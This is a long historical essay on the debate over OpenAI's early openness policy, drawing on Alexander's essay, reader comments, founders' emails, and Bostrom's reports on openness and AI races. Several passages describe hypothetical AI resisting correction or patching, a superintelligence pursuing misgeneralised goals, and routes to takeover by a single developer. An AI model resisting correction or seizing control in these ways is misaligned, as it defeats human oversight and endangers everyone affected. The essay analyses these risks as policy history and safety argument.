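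The commenter haishan wrote that a thousand times as many neurons would need at least a thousand times as much computing. Alexander replied that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, would soon remove small bottlenecks, unless someone bought a thousand computers first. But if capacity doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about twenty years, which is a slow takeoff. Alexander's reply therefore depends on someone buying a thousand computers, which few people can do.

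Alexander also wrote that inventors took until the nineteenth century to build a vehicle as fast as a running human, and then only four years to build one twice as fast. A reader offered chariots and sailing ships as counterexamples. The comparison is still useful against anyone who expects AI to level off at human ability, since human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines, but it can't be used to predict how quickly AI will pass that level.

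### Why control might be hard

Google could patch its maps when they sent drivers over cliffs, but Alexander argued that a clever machine might resist being patched. He compared it to humans meeting aliens who said they had created us but had mistakenly left out a gene that would make us eat our children. If the aliens asked us to line up to receive the gene, we would understand them perfectly well and still fight them.

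The two premises reinforce each other. If AI advances quickly from cow-level to superhuman, developers have to do most of their testing on cow-level AI and hope that the results still hold for a system with far more ways to cause trouble. Alexander thought this might be possible with a lot of careful work, but that open release would take away the time for it.

A reader named Daniel gave Alexander the best reply, arguing that the control problem amounts to a testable prediction that bugs get worse as programs get smarter. If AI as clever as a rat behaved in unexpected and harmful ways, OpenAI could publish that result, while a company might keep it secret. Publication would give governments a reason to regulate all AI developers.

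Alexander answered that some failures don't appear until a system is clever enough to invent things. In his example, evolution gave animals an urge to have sex, which led flatworms, rats and monkeys to reproduce, but humans invented contraceptives and could satisfy the urge without reproducing. No experiment on rats would have revealed this flaw. He also wrote that a dog that wants to make you happy will lick you, and a person will buy you a present, but a superintelligence might open your skull and attach electrodes to your brain's pleasure center.

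The commenter Gbdub asked how adding neurons could be enough to get from rat to human if that step changes the kind of mind involved. Size alone can't be what matters, Gbdub wrote, "otherwise I'd be hearing more about the Blue Whale Space Program". The two claims are compatible if a gradual increase in ability suddenly brings a new option within reach, as it did with contraception, but Alexander did not make that argument, and it would need its own evidence. Another commenter, Dirdle, added that Daniel's tests might do harm. Researchers would patch a bug in the flatworm, then one in the rat, and each success would make them more confident about a later stage where they might not get a second try.

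Daniel's reply is partly right, because some failures will surely show up early. But Alexander argues against publishing the means to build powerful AI, which gives nobody a reason to hide those failures. A laboratory could keep its designs secret and still publish every alarming test result.

Other commenters argued about whether a designer could avoid the problem by not specifying the goal in advance. TheAncientGeek suggested telling the machine to find out what people want and then do it, arguing that any machine smart enough to be dangerous would be smart enough to get this right. Vox Imperatoris replied that developers will build AI in stages, and that the early versions won't understand the instruction. Whatever goal those versions actually have may survive into later ones, which will understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it. The two disagreed about whether a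 machine's goals improve along with its understanding, and neither could cite an existing machine that settled the question.

### Four possible worlds

Alexander called open release a trade-off and described two scenarios for judging it, one where takeoff is fast and AI is hard to control, and one where takeoff is slow and AI is easy to control. His discussion of monopolies covers a third, where takeoff is fast and AI is easy to control. He didn't analyze the fourth, where takeoff is slow and AI is hard to control, so that cell of the table is an inference from the rest of his argument.

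| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Many comparable AIs exist and do as their owners ask. What matters is who the owners are. **Openness helps.** | Systems misbehave while they are still weak, and people have time to respond. Openness spreads the warnings and the faulty systems alike. **Unclear.** |
| **Fast takeoff** | Whoever finishes first gains overwhelming power and can use it. Openness gives Dr. Evil a better chance of being first. **Openness hurts.** | Whoever finishes first loses control. Openness lets the least careful developer finish first. **Openness hurts most.** |

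Openness is clearly better in only one cell, though someone who thinks that cell is by far the most likely could still favor openness. Alexander mostly avoided saying which world we live in and asked what would happen if it were not the convenient one. In the copy that FLI ran, however, he wrote, "I think we live in a different world".

One anonymous commenter pointed out that the table needs dates. A fast takeoff is most dangerous if it comes soon, before anyone has solved the control problem. If it came after researchers knew how to build safe AI, many safe AIs could go through it together and might keep one another in check, as Musk hoped. Alexander agreed in the comments that superhuman AI was probably more than forty years away, but he still thought that OpenAI had changed the field.

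### How bad would a monopoly be?

Openness is supposed to prevent one company or person from controlling AI. Alexander considered how such control might go wrong to decide whether preventing it was worth the risk.

The mildest possibility was that one company would dominate a product everyone needs. Microsoft once did, and it terrified people, but Apple and Google then overtook it. Another possibility was that AI might make the rich richer. Alexander found this a strange worry about software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and refused to weigh "rich people get premium versions of things" against "human race likely destroyed". If a company grew too powerful, he expected the government to break it up or regulate it.

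Alexander considers whether a company with advanced AI could become stronger than the government. He argues that a government would probably act when it noticed a rival with, say, a quarter of its own power. A company could get past that point only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to respond. That would be a fast takeoff, in which OpenAI's remedy of openness wouldn't help.

The remaining scenario was a company that grew powerful in secret. Alexander imagined Google taking over the world and asked whether its co-founder Larry Page would really be a worse ruler than some existing ones. He said he would prefer constitutional government, but that a Google takeover was still nowhere near as bad as extinction.

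Alexander's case depends heavily on that ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that open release adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction and takes ten points off the chance that a company ends up ruling everyone. Open release is then better if such rule is more than a tenth as bad as extinction. Alexander gave no figures but plainly thought it was far less bad than that. Some of his readers disagreed. Sok Puppette would "rather be turned into paperclips than ruled by Dr. Evil". Murphy replied that even an evil person has recognizably human values and probably wouldn't destroy everything that makes us human.

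The survey also leaves out some serious harms. Saul Degraw asked what would happen if AI could do 75% of human jobs, and its owners kept the profits and used their political influence to block any basic income for everyone else. Cheap copies of Windows don't rule this out, because a company can give its software away and still own the machines that have replaced its customers at work.

Alexander also relied heavily on governments to restrain monopolists, but his Microsoft example is weak support for that. By his own account, the government kept threatening to break the company up, but competitors reduced its dominance. His list of possible monopolists contains companies and rich people but no states. A commenter called Chris thought the most likely bad outcome was an irresponsible American military with its own AI, since nobody could regulate it. Totient worried about the Chinese government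 using secret algorithms to score its citizens' loyalty, and wanted the best methods to be public so that people could defend themselves.

One objection to Alexander's argument is that if governments can restrain a company that is too powerful, they should also be able to restrain one that is too careless. Alexander wrote in the comments that he had always considered government regulation of AI a terrible idea and still thought it was probably a bad one at this stage, though he could imagine supporting it if things got desperate. His best defense is that people can see a monopoly growing, while Dr. Amoral may look like any other programmer until the AI is running.

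vV_Vv rewrote the parable to make a different complaint. In this version the sponsors come to their senses and destroy their work, leaving nuclear research to three secretive corporations called Noocle, Facenuke and Femtosoft, which are racing to build commercial nuclear rockets. Why was Alexander against open research but not against secret research by companies that cared only about profit? In fairness, he did not admire those companies. He was comparing an open OpenAI with a closed one, and nothing in the rewritten parable shows that the open one would be safer. It does show that closing OpenAI would still leave the rest of the field in the hands of people Alexander considered amoral.

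### Bombs, secrets and supercomputers

Alexander ended his survey with the real history of nuclear weapons. America had them first, mostly failed to press its advantage, and then let the Russians steal the plans. Countries from Israel to North Korea now have the bomb, and, he wrote, "things are pretty okay". He concluded that the world can survive a temporary monopoly but would not have survived giving plans for unstable super-bombs to every library.

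The same history can support other conclusions, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after America did, even though the American program was among the most closely guarded secrets of the war. Sok Puppette argued that unscrupulous people are better at stealing than scrupulous ones, so secrecy might fail against the developers it was meant to stop. And if anyone could make atomic bombs from Model T parts, keeping the recipe secret in 1925 would only have delayed the bombs until 1935. But a ten-year delay would matter if Dr. Good needed three years for testing, so this objection doesn't fully answer Alexander.

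"Pretty okay" is also generous, because the world may have survived the spread of nuclear weapons partly by luck. Another reader, Hackworth, mentioned the Cuban missile crisis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

The commenter TD made probably the most damaging point about the analogy, that nuclear weapons are rare because enriching uranium is very hard, even though the basic principles have been public for decades. Whether AI could stay secret, and whether publishing it would matter much, therefore depends on what a builder needs besides the basic principles. Ruben suggested that the first superhuman AIs would need supercomputers, which would limit them to the few who could pay for the hardware and electricity. Hibbard assumed something similar in his reply to the essay, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency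 in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A decade later, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he had pictured AI as algorithms that could simply leak.

A commenter called Nebu replied to Ruben that the need for hardware was little comfort if a single running copy could doom everyone. That need does reduce the danger, since only people with a supercomputer could run the AI carelessly. But Alexander most feared well-funded teams in a hurry, and they could afford one. In an email that Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes, Sutskever privately acknowledged the danger from "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware".

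### Early research and finished systems

Alexander wrote about publishing research and publishing a working AI as if they were almost the same. In one passage, the hypothetical Dr. Good's team releases "all the basic principles", and Dr. Amoral puts them into a supercomputer and turns it on. In another, Dr. Amoral downloads the finished program. In 2015 OpenAI had neither the basic principles of such an AI nor a finished program to release.

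An academic AI researcher who commented as quiot knew many of the people at OpenAI and expected them to do ordinary research on tasks such as recognizing cats, translating languages and playing Atari games. Universities and companies already published most such work. Murphy gave the example of a classmate who had used published papers to write a translation program from scratch. It scored only a few points below Google's and was far better than the best one on the web fifteen years earlier, which had been terrible. On this argument, Dr. Evil could manage without OpenAI if he had a subscription to the journals and half a dozen computer science graduates.

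Alexander accepted that this point had some merit. He was worried because the people most concerned about safety had decided to make superintelligence safe by giving it away, which seemed to him different from sharing ideas about translation. Nebu defended Alexander by citing what Altman had told Levy about superhuman AI. Alexander was taking the founders at their word about the distant future, while quiot was describing their immediate work.

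Chris argued that nobody yet knew whether takeoff would be fast and that doing research was the best way to find out, so OpenAI should share its work for now and stop if the signs turned bad. Bostrom later made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judging openness mostly beneficial in the short term and its longer-term effects complex.

Chris's plan depends on somebody noticing the signs in time. On Alexander's scale of intelligence, an AI at 90 is at the level of a cow, which would not alarm anyone enough to stop publishing. By then the basic principles might be in print, and the remaining step might be the extra zero. Another commenter, Aegeus, asked what unsafe research would look like. A recipe for a self-improving machine would obviously qualify, but any single advance toward one would be much harder to classify. Early publication can also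 do harm even if nothing published is dangerous in itself. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later forum post, points out that shared results help new competitors start up, and some of them may care less about safety.

It was also uncertain whether OpenAI had left itself the option to stop being open. James Babcock wrote in the comments that the word "safely" had given the founders that option, and that someone had silently deleted it from their statement two days after the launch. The Kurzweil Library's launch-day quotation casts doubt on that date. Babcock guessed that the founders were afraid of offending researchers who hated any talk of disaster, and he found that fear more frightening than the edit.

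### "An act of desperation"

Alexander seemed much less sure of himself in the last part of the essay. Musk, Altman and Thiel were involved, and they understood the risk. He hoped most of all that they were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't. Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple mistake, because people like them usually correct their mistakes quickly.

Alexander feared a possibility worse than either of these, that OpenAI was "an act of desperation". From talking to some people involved in the field, he got the impression that competition was heating up and that several teams, each with its own Dr. Amoral, were moving faster than anyone had expected. He thought a Dr. Good would struggle to keep up and stay careful. OpenAI might therefore be Dr. Good's big gamble that help from academics and open-source programmers would put him far enough ahead to do at least some safety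 research.

Alexander did not name the people he had talked to or the teams they meant, so readers could not check the report. If it was accurate, it also weakened his own argument, because his case against publishing depends on Dr. Good being ahead. If Dr. Amoral is already ahead, Dr. Good gives away much less by publishing and might gain more from the help. Secrecy would then protect nobody until Dr. Good caught up, unless publishing would help a third team more reckless than either. Alexander's argument could still hold, but it would depend on guesses about who is ahead and who would read the papers.

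A commenter called Chris H offered a more flattering theory, that the founders were only pretending to be relaxed about safety. According to this theory, researchers who thought safety concerns were silly would never share their work with a laboratory full of people who took them seriously, so OpenAI had to appear unworried. Several readers liked the idea, and one joked that it was good analysis "that we must never speak of again". The only evidence anyone offered for it was that the founders' behavior was otherwise puzzling.

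Alexander said he would not question the decision if better-informed people had thought the strategy through. But he was scared that things had reached this point, and wrote that humanity might "blunder our way into extinction" because it could not cooperate. He hoped that OpenAI's leaders knew what they were doing, would not skimp on safety research, and had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

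## The case for many AIs, and how OpenAI's founders answered

Alexander complained that OpenAI needed "a much stronger case than anything I've seen so far" for fearing the owners of AI more than AI that nobody controls. Two advocates of open-source AI, whose code anyone may read, run and change, had been building such a case for years. Bill Hibbard, a retired University of Wisconsin scientist, had given away visualization software since 1989. Ben Goertzel had co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, in 2008.

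### Why give it away?

The strongest part of the case concerns domination by one owner. In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard compared the designers of superhuman AI to officials and company directors, who make decisions on other people's behalf and stay honest mainly because those people can see what they do. AI's designers would be acting for everyone, whether they liked it or not, and would be strongly tempted to serve themselves. Hibbard concluded that everyone should be able to see the design.

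Hibbard had also answered the nuclear comparison seven years before Alexander made it. He argued that nuclear weapons are only good for killing, so a government that uses them destroys wealth and loses legitimacy. A small group with the only superintelligence could use it selfishly without losing anything, and could also use it to stop anyone else from building another. If Hibbard is right, we can learn very little from America's failure to exploit its nuclear monopoly about what a company would do with an AI monopoly. But Alexander could accept this and still think that extinction was far worse than a small group using AI selfishly.

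Secrecy may also fail to prevent misuse. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) warned that someone could subvert a closed project's leaders, outsiders could seize the project by force, or a member could defect for money or power. They acknowledged that terrorists might misuse an open project, but noted that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print. People who join such groups can rarely turn cutting-edge research into a working system. This is reassuring only while that skill is scarce, and a sufficiently capable AI could supply both the skill and the knowledge.

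Open-source programmers have a saying, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, and thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. This works well for programs that people write, because a reader can point to the faulty line, but a trained neural network has no such line. On a podcast that Muehlhauser (2016) transcribed in *Sutskever on Talking Machines*, Sutskever said that when he searched his photos for dogs, the results sometimes included a picture that clearly wasn't a dog, and it was hard to tell why. Outsiders can still test a network they can't read, and there are more of them than any laboratory could hire. But testing takes time, and in the race Alexander describes, somebody switches the AI on before they finish.

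Openness also appealed more to small laboratories than to large ones. If nobody shares their work, the developer with the most money, data and researchers will probably win, and in 2015 that was Google. On launch day Musk told OpenAI's staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", in a message that *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. A laboratory in that position has little to hide and can gain a lot from other people's help. But Google could also read OpenAI's papers, and it had more computers to test the ideas on.

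### Karpathy and Goertzel in December

The last part of the case is that early research is far from producing anything dangerous. Andrej Karpathy made this argument to Fan on the Tuesday after the launch, two days before Alexander's essay appeared. SingularityHUB published the interview on 20 December. Fan asked whether AI research needed restraints for safety. "No, not top-down, at least right now," Karpathy answered. He thought it safer to have more experts who knew about one another's work. He saw no threat in the next five or ten years beyond the effects of automation, and thought superintelligence would require something different in kind from improvements to existing systems.

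Karpathy left room for exceptions to openness. He compared AI to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that scientists had recently met in Washington to discuss, and said that if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, "we'd have to talk about it". When Fan asked whether OpenAI was comfortable as a gatekeeper, Karpathy called his position a "lesser evil" argument and added, "I think it's still bad." He suggested multiplying a 1% chance of a wild breakthrough by the harm of a few companies monopolizing it, which "starts to sound scary". He didn't make the same calculation for the harm of everyone having the breakthrough.

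He also anticipated Alexander's argument from evolution. He found chimp-level AI as scary as human-level AI, because nature got from chimps to humans in "a blink of an eye" and AI researchers might easily overshoot in the same way. But he took comfort from the field's history of fast but incremental progress, without sudden "eureka" breakthroughs. If both observations are right, publishing is harmless for a long time and then quickly becomes dangerous, so the period covered by "at least right now" would have to end before AI reached chimp level.

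Goertzel was the most enthusiastic. In *OpenAI — quick thoughts*, posted that December, he called the laboratory "a Very Good Thing" and was heartened that its founders, like him, saw open-sourcing advanced AI as the best practical route to safety. He had something to gain, since he hoped that OpenAI would one day put money and staff into OpenCog. He and Pitt had also argued that it was better to develop general AI soon, together with a theory of its ethics, than to wait until computers were so powerful that careless developers could succeed by brute force. Alexander wanted time for testing, but on this argument the delay would also give Dr. Amoral cheaper hardware.

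Goertzel had credited the founders with a firmer policy than they actually had. On a later page of links about open AI, he warned that OpenAI was "not (currently) committed to open and transparent development for the long term".

### Hibbard's reply to Alexander

In March 2016, Hibbard and Goertzel were collecting signatures for a petition. The accompanying article, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, called OpenAI and similar projects "excellent steps in the right direction" but observed that closed development had far more money, computers and people. It also called for openness about what AI is used for as well as how it works.

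Krakovna of FLI objected on the petition's mailing list, in the thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She supported transparency but thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous because laypeople might run buggy code and bad actors might get code without safeguards. She quoted Karpathy to show that OpenAI took a similar view. The next day, 16 March, Hibbard posted a reply directed at Alexander's essay.

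Hibbard argued that a fast takeoff was unlikely. The first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and the winner of the race to build it would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so neither its hardware nor its efficiency could suddenly multiply. He added that intelligence also depends on knowledge, which a machine has to gain by interacting with the world, and that this takes time. He also thought that early systems would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop Dr. Evil's or Dr. Amoral's project if the public insisted.

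The claim about computing has held up well, and better than what OpenAI's research director, Sutskever, believed at the time. In February 2016, he wrote to Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that massive clusters of computers, though well worth getting, "play a less important role". According to OpenAI, its leaders realized only in early 2017 that general AI would take vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the AI company Anthropic had agreed to pay Musk's company SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, which is more each month than OpenAI's donors pledged in total in 2015.

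Hibbard's inference from the claim is less secure. Winning a race shows that a developer is more efficient than its rivals, but it may still be far from the limit of efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that needs a warehouse of computers to match one could be made much more efficient. If someone found a method ten times as efficient, the same computers could do ten times as much work.

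Hibbard's second argument against Alexander's extra zero was that larger brains have more connections per neuron. He wrote that this keeps the number of steps needed to get from one part of the network to another at about 2.6, across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand. He gave no formula, but a standard approximation for random networks shows roughly how many connections this would take. With N neurons and k connections each, the typical number of steps is about log N / log k. Keeping that at 2.6 means that k grows as N^(1/2.6), and the total number of connections as N^1.38. Ten times as many neurons then need about 24 times as many connections. Growth is therefore more expensive than Alexander supposed, but a rich developer could afford 24 times as many connections, and nobody knew whether artificial networks had to be wired like mammal brains.

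Hibbard disagreed with his ally about whether secret AI projects could be detected. Goertzel and Pitt had written that monitoring AI development would be "next to impossible", since it has none of the large physical effects that let countries notice one another's nuclear tests. Hibbard has a partial answer if AI needs enormous computing centers, because buildings that size are hard to miss. But finding a computing center doesn't reveal what is running inside, and the plan fails if the secret project belongs to the government that is supposed to stop such projects. Hibbard later added, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, that bad actors need data about the world more than algorithms, and that gathering it would expose them.

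Expensive computing also protects only against people who have the design but not the finished system. Training a large network costs far more than running it, so anyone who receives a finished system avoids most of the expense that Hibbard was counting on.

If human-level AI needs resources that few institutions have, publishing the design doesn't spread power very widely. Hibbard accepted this, and so disagreed with Musk and Altman as well as with Alexander. He expected a world shaped by "a few large AIs", whose early lead would earn money to buy more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could watch the AIs' owners, and gave the example of Volkswagen, which could hide what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He most feared AI that subtly persuades people in conversation, which he saw as a natural extension of the advertising that pays for free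 internet services.

The Volkswagen example supports Krakovna's side too, since an inspector could have read the company's code without every driver owning a copy. But Hibbard also asked a question Alexander had skipped: "how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?"

### One hour on 2 January 2016

OpenAI's founders had already discussed Alexander's essay among themselves, because Demis Hassabis had sent it to Musk. Hassabis ran DeepMind, the rival that worried Musk most. On 2 January, he emailed Musk about the interviews in which Musk and Altman had been praising open-source AI. He hoped Musk realized that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety, and wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments, mentioned other important considerations without listing them, and asked for Musk's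 counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later. Sutskever replied at 9:06. He accurately summarized the essay's argument that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He didn't dispute either condition. He thought OpenAI should "start being less open" "as we get closer to building AI". He wrote that OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In parentheses he added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

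Musk answered at 9:11: "Yup."

The public learned of this in stages. On 5 March 2024, during its dispute with Musk, OpenAI published a post quoting Sutskever's lines about becoming less open, and Musk's "Yup", as evidence that Musk had understood the plan. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before the remark about recruitment. The email archive, which draws on court filings and OpenAI's 2024 posts, has the whole exchange with the first sender's name blacked out. Hassabis's name came out through documents from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* (2026) reported it on 5 May, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) printed the full exchange in August.

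Hassabis had competitive reasons to criticize OpenAI. On launch day Altman had told Musk of reports that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and DeepMind, which kept much of its work private, had good reason to dislike a rival that called openness a duty. Musk was suspicious of DeepMind too, and wrote in February that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis in those years, called most of what the founders' emails said about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). The argument Hassabis passed on doesn't depend on these rivalries, since Alexander had made it without any stake in DeepMind.

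The founders had planned exceptions to openness from the start, so Sutskever's email does not show that Alexander changed OpenAI's policy. In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, a draft of the launch statement from that November, promised to share the group's work freely "with an exception for safety", and named existential risk among the problems ahead. The founders cut both phrases before publication. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", which may explain the cuts, though no email gives the reason. In December, Alexander and the LessWrong commenters therefore criticized a policy of total openness that the founders had not privately adopted. They could hardly have known this, since Altman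 had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone.

The remark about recruitment is compatible with sincere concern for safety. Alexander hoped the best researchers would join Dr. Good, and researchers like to publish, so a laboratory that cared about safety might share harmless early work to attract them. But Musk and Altman gave a quite different reason in public, which was that spreading AI widely would keep anyone from abusing it.

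### The Reddit session

A week later the founders said some of this in public, when seven members of the research team, including Sutskever, Brockman and Karpathy, took questions on Reddit's machine-learning forum. Futurism published a selection and reported that the session was on a Saturday, which matches the date given in *Timeline of OpenAI*, 9 January 2016.

Sutskever explained the name almost as he had in the email, saying that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible. For now, that meant publishing papers and code. OpenAI would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result if it discovered something that made malicious systems easy to build. He didn't repeat that it was fine not to share the science. He also agreed that the control problem would need solving at some point. His example was a robot whose reward function, the measure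 of success it tries to maximize, is a large neural network, so nobody can easily predict what goals it will pursue. Asked who would judge the ethics of the work, he said that OpenAI had a "seed committee" of Musk and Altman and would expand it seriously over time.

One questioner asked Brockman how well OpenAI's culture would help it recognize signs of danger, and what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman answered only the second question. He said the mission of benefiting humanity was fixed and everything else, including openness, was a tactic, so "we'll prioritize safety given an irreconcilable conflict". He promised to be transparent about any change of approach, "unless doing so seems itself unsafe".

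That March, Brockman drafted similar answers for a fact-checker at Wired and sent them to Musk, who approved them. Brockman wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better to delay sharing a potentially dangerous technology.

### What the answers left open

Within a month of the launch, the founders had conceded Alexander's main point. They agreed that publishing everything all the way to superhuman AI could be dangerous and that controlling such AI was a real problem. Readers could have learned from Reddit that Altman's promise to Levy was not OpenAI's policy.

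Alexander had also hoped for a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, but the founders offered much less on this. The committee's two members were both businessmen, one of them a major donor, and they were the two people who had promised Levy the most openness. "As we get closer" works as a rule only if somebody notices in time, so Brockman's silence on how OpenAI would recognize danger matters more than his promise.

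Accepting the control problem didn't commit them to much work on it either. On the podcast later that January, Sutskever thought there was "nothing to lose" from starting to think about safety, but said the questions might seem "a bit premature" until researchers built systems that learned their own goals. He would have liked to see theoretical research, which MIRI had been trying to do for years, but it wasn't clear to him how anyone could do it.

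Nobody at OpenAI answered the worry that another well-funded competitor would make everyone hurry, and Musk's emails lend it some support. In February he wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, to show leading researchers that OpenAI was serious.

The concession also conflicted with the case for many AIs, which Brockman repeated in his second answer for Wired. If many agents had "about the same capabilities", he argued, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But if OpenAI shares its early work and withholds its most powerful systems, other people's AIs won't have about the same capabilities, and the check disappears at the stage when Altman thought it would be needed. As a substitute, Brockman proposed giving away the benefits of the research even when OpenAI kept the research itself. OpenAI would then decide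 what counted as a benefit and who received it, and outsiders would have to trust its intentions.

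## The Future of Humanity Institute on openness and racing

OpenAI's founders planned to share their early work and hold more back later, but they had published no detailed argument that this was wise. In 2016 Bostrom examined the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 26-page report from the Future of Humanity Institute. He knew of no earlier academic work on it. The journal Global Policy published a version in February 2017.

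OpenAI appears in the report twice. Bostrom observed that companies such as Google and Facebook already published much of their research, and that the new laboratory even had "openness explicitly built into its brand identity". Later he cited OpenAI as an example of support for openness as a way to keep anyone from monopolizing AI, and quoted Musk's remark to Levy about "AI superpower". He didn't say whether founding OpenAI had been a good idea. He thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments and discussion, but nobody from OpenAI's founding team. One of the DeepMind founders, Hassabis, had warned Musk against open-sourcing AI that January.

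### Faster progress

Bostrom usually used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. No large developer was completely open. He pointed out that a laboratory could go much further than any had, for instance by letting outsiders watch its meetings through webcams.

When a laboratory gives away software it already has, more people can use it at almost no extra cost. Bostrom expected this benefit to be small because so much was already public. Over several years, the effect on new research matters more. If a law or custom forced every company to share, inventions would bring in less money and companies might do less research. Some incentives would survive, since an inventor still gets a head start and a company that does its own research is better at using other people's. The best young researchers also prefer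 employers who let them publish. Sutskever gave this reason for openness in his private email to Musk, and Bostrom called it "quite independent of any altruistic concern".

OpenAI was a single donor-funded laboratory that chose to share its research, and its choice did not require anyone else to give up profits. Bostrom thought such a laboratory would plausibly speed up progress, although he cited one economic model in which free research drives out so much commercial research that growth falls.

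He welcomed faster progress in the near and medium term. Self-driving vehicles, for example, might eventually prevent most of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year. He expected economic growth to outweigh any lost jobs or added inequality, as it had after the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that in the near term "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". He based this largely on how earlier technologies had turned out, so the strength of his conclusion depends on how closely AI resembles earlier kinds of automation.

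Bostrom argued that, in the long run, faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so they gain less than others from a general move toward openness. The first commenter on LessWrong had a similar worry about the relative speed of safety research. But Bostrom gave this concern little weight because he doubted that slightly more openness would change AI's arrival date by much. He worried more about how close together the competitors would be when it arrived.

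### A closer race

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, and more of them will be near the front. In Bostrom's example, the control method takes six months to design, build and test, and nobody can start until the rest of the AI works. With rivals this close, a team that stops for those six months may lose its lead to a team that doesn't. Alexander's Dr. Good had the same problem because he published his finished design. In Bostrom's version, the problem arises without anyone publishing anything so dangerous, because years of ordinary sharing have already left the competitors close together.

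A leader with close rivals also can't use a safe AI that performs worse than an unsafe one without falling behind. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower, only a team with a large lead can use it and stay in front while looking for something better.

In the slides for a January talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), Bostrom guessed that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little and a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and would have no lead if they shared everything. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken. Bostrom nevertheless recommended "openness for now", provided that the leading groups prepared to pool their research later and to stop sharing it until it was safe.

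Musk hoped to prevent a small group from monopolizing AI, and a close race does make that less likely. Bostrom accepted this but thought that a world with many independent powers had dangers of its own. Like some of the LessWrong commenters, he feared that attack might become much easier than defense, for example if biotechnology let people easily engineer a destructive microbe. He therefore saw some value in what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship or an arrangement in which many people have a say.

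He also rejected the argument that openness would be safer because many AIs would keep one another in check. If laboratories share their code, their AIs may have the same flaw and fail in the same way. He added that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them. And if several AIs were safer than one, a single developer could build them all and make sure they were evenly matched.

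Bostrom thought the idea would work if different developers gave their AIs different goals, no AI or alliance of AIs was strong enough to take over, and the AIs competed for human customers as companies do. But companies behave tolerably because a state enforces the law. He thought that without a state strong enough to enforce it on AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by siding with a powerful neighbor.

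Openness could even help a small group to take over. Bostrom showed this with a simple model in which building AI requires k key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding each idea, and p^k of finding them all. A team of n researchers has a probability q = 1 − e^(−rny) of finding each idea, and q^k of finding them all. If ry is 0.1 and the team has ten members, the team is about 6.6 times as likely as the lone researcher to find a given idea, but about 290 times as likely to find all three if three are needed.

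The loner needs all three ideas if everyone works in secret, and so has almost no chance of beating the team, but the chances are much better if everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing. If computers are already powerful enough for that idea to produce a superintelligence, the loner could end up in control. If computing power is scarce instead, sharing ideas shifts influence toward whoever can buy the most computers. Bostrom didn't know whether ideas or computing power would be scarce, so he couldn't say whether openness would strengthen or weaken governments and large companies.

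### How the race model works

Three years before his report on openness, Bostrom helped build a mathematical model of how competition erodes safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

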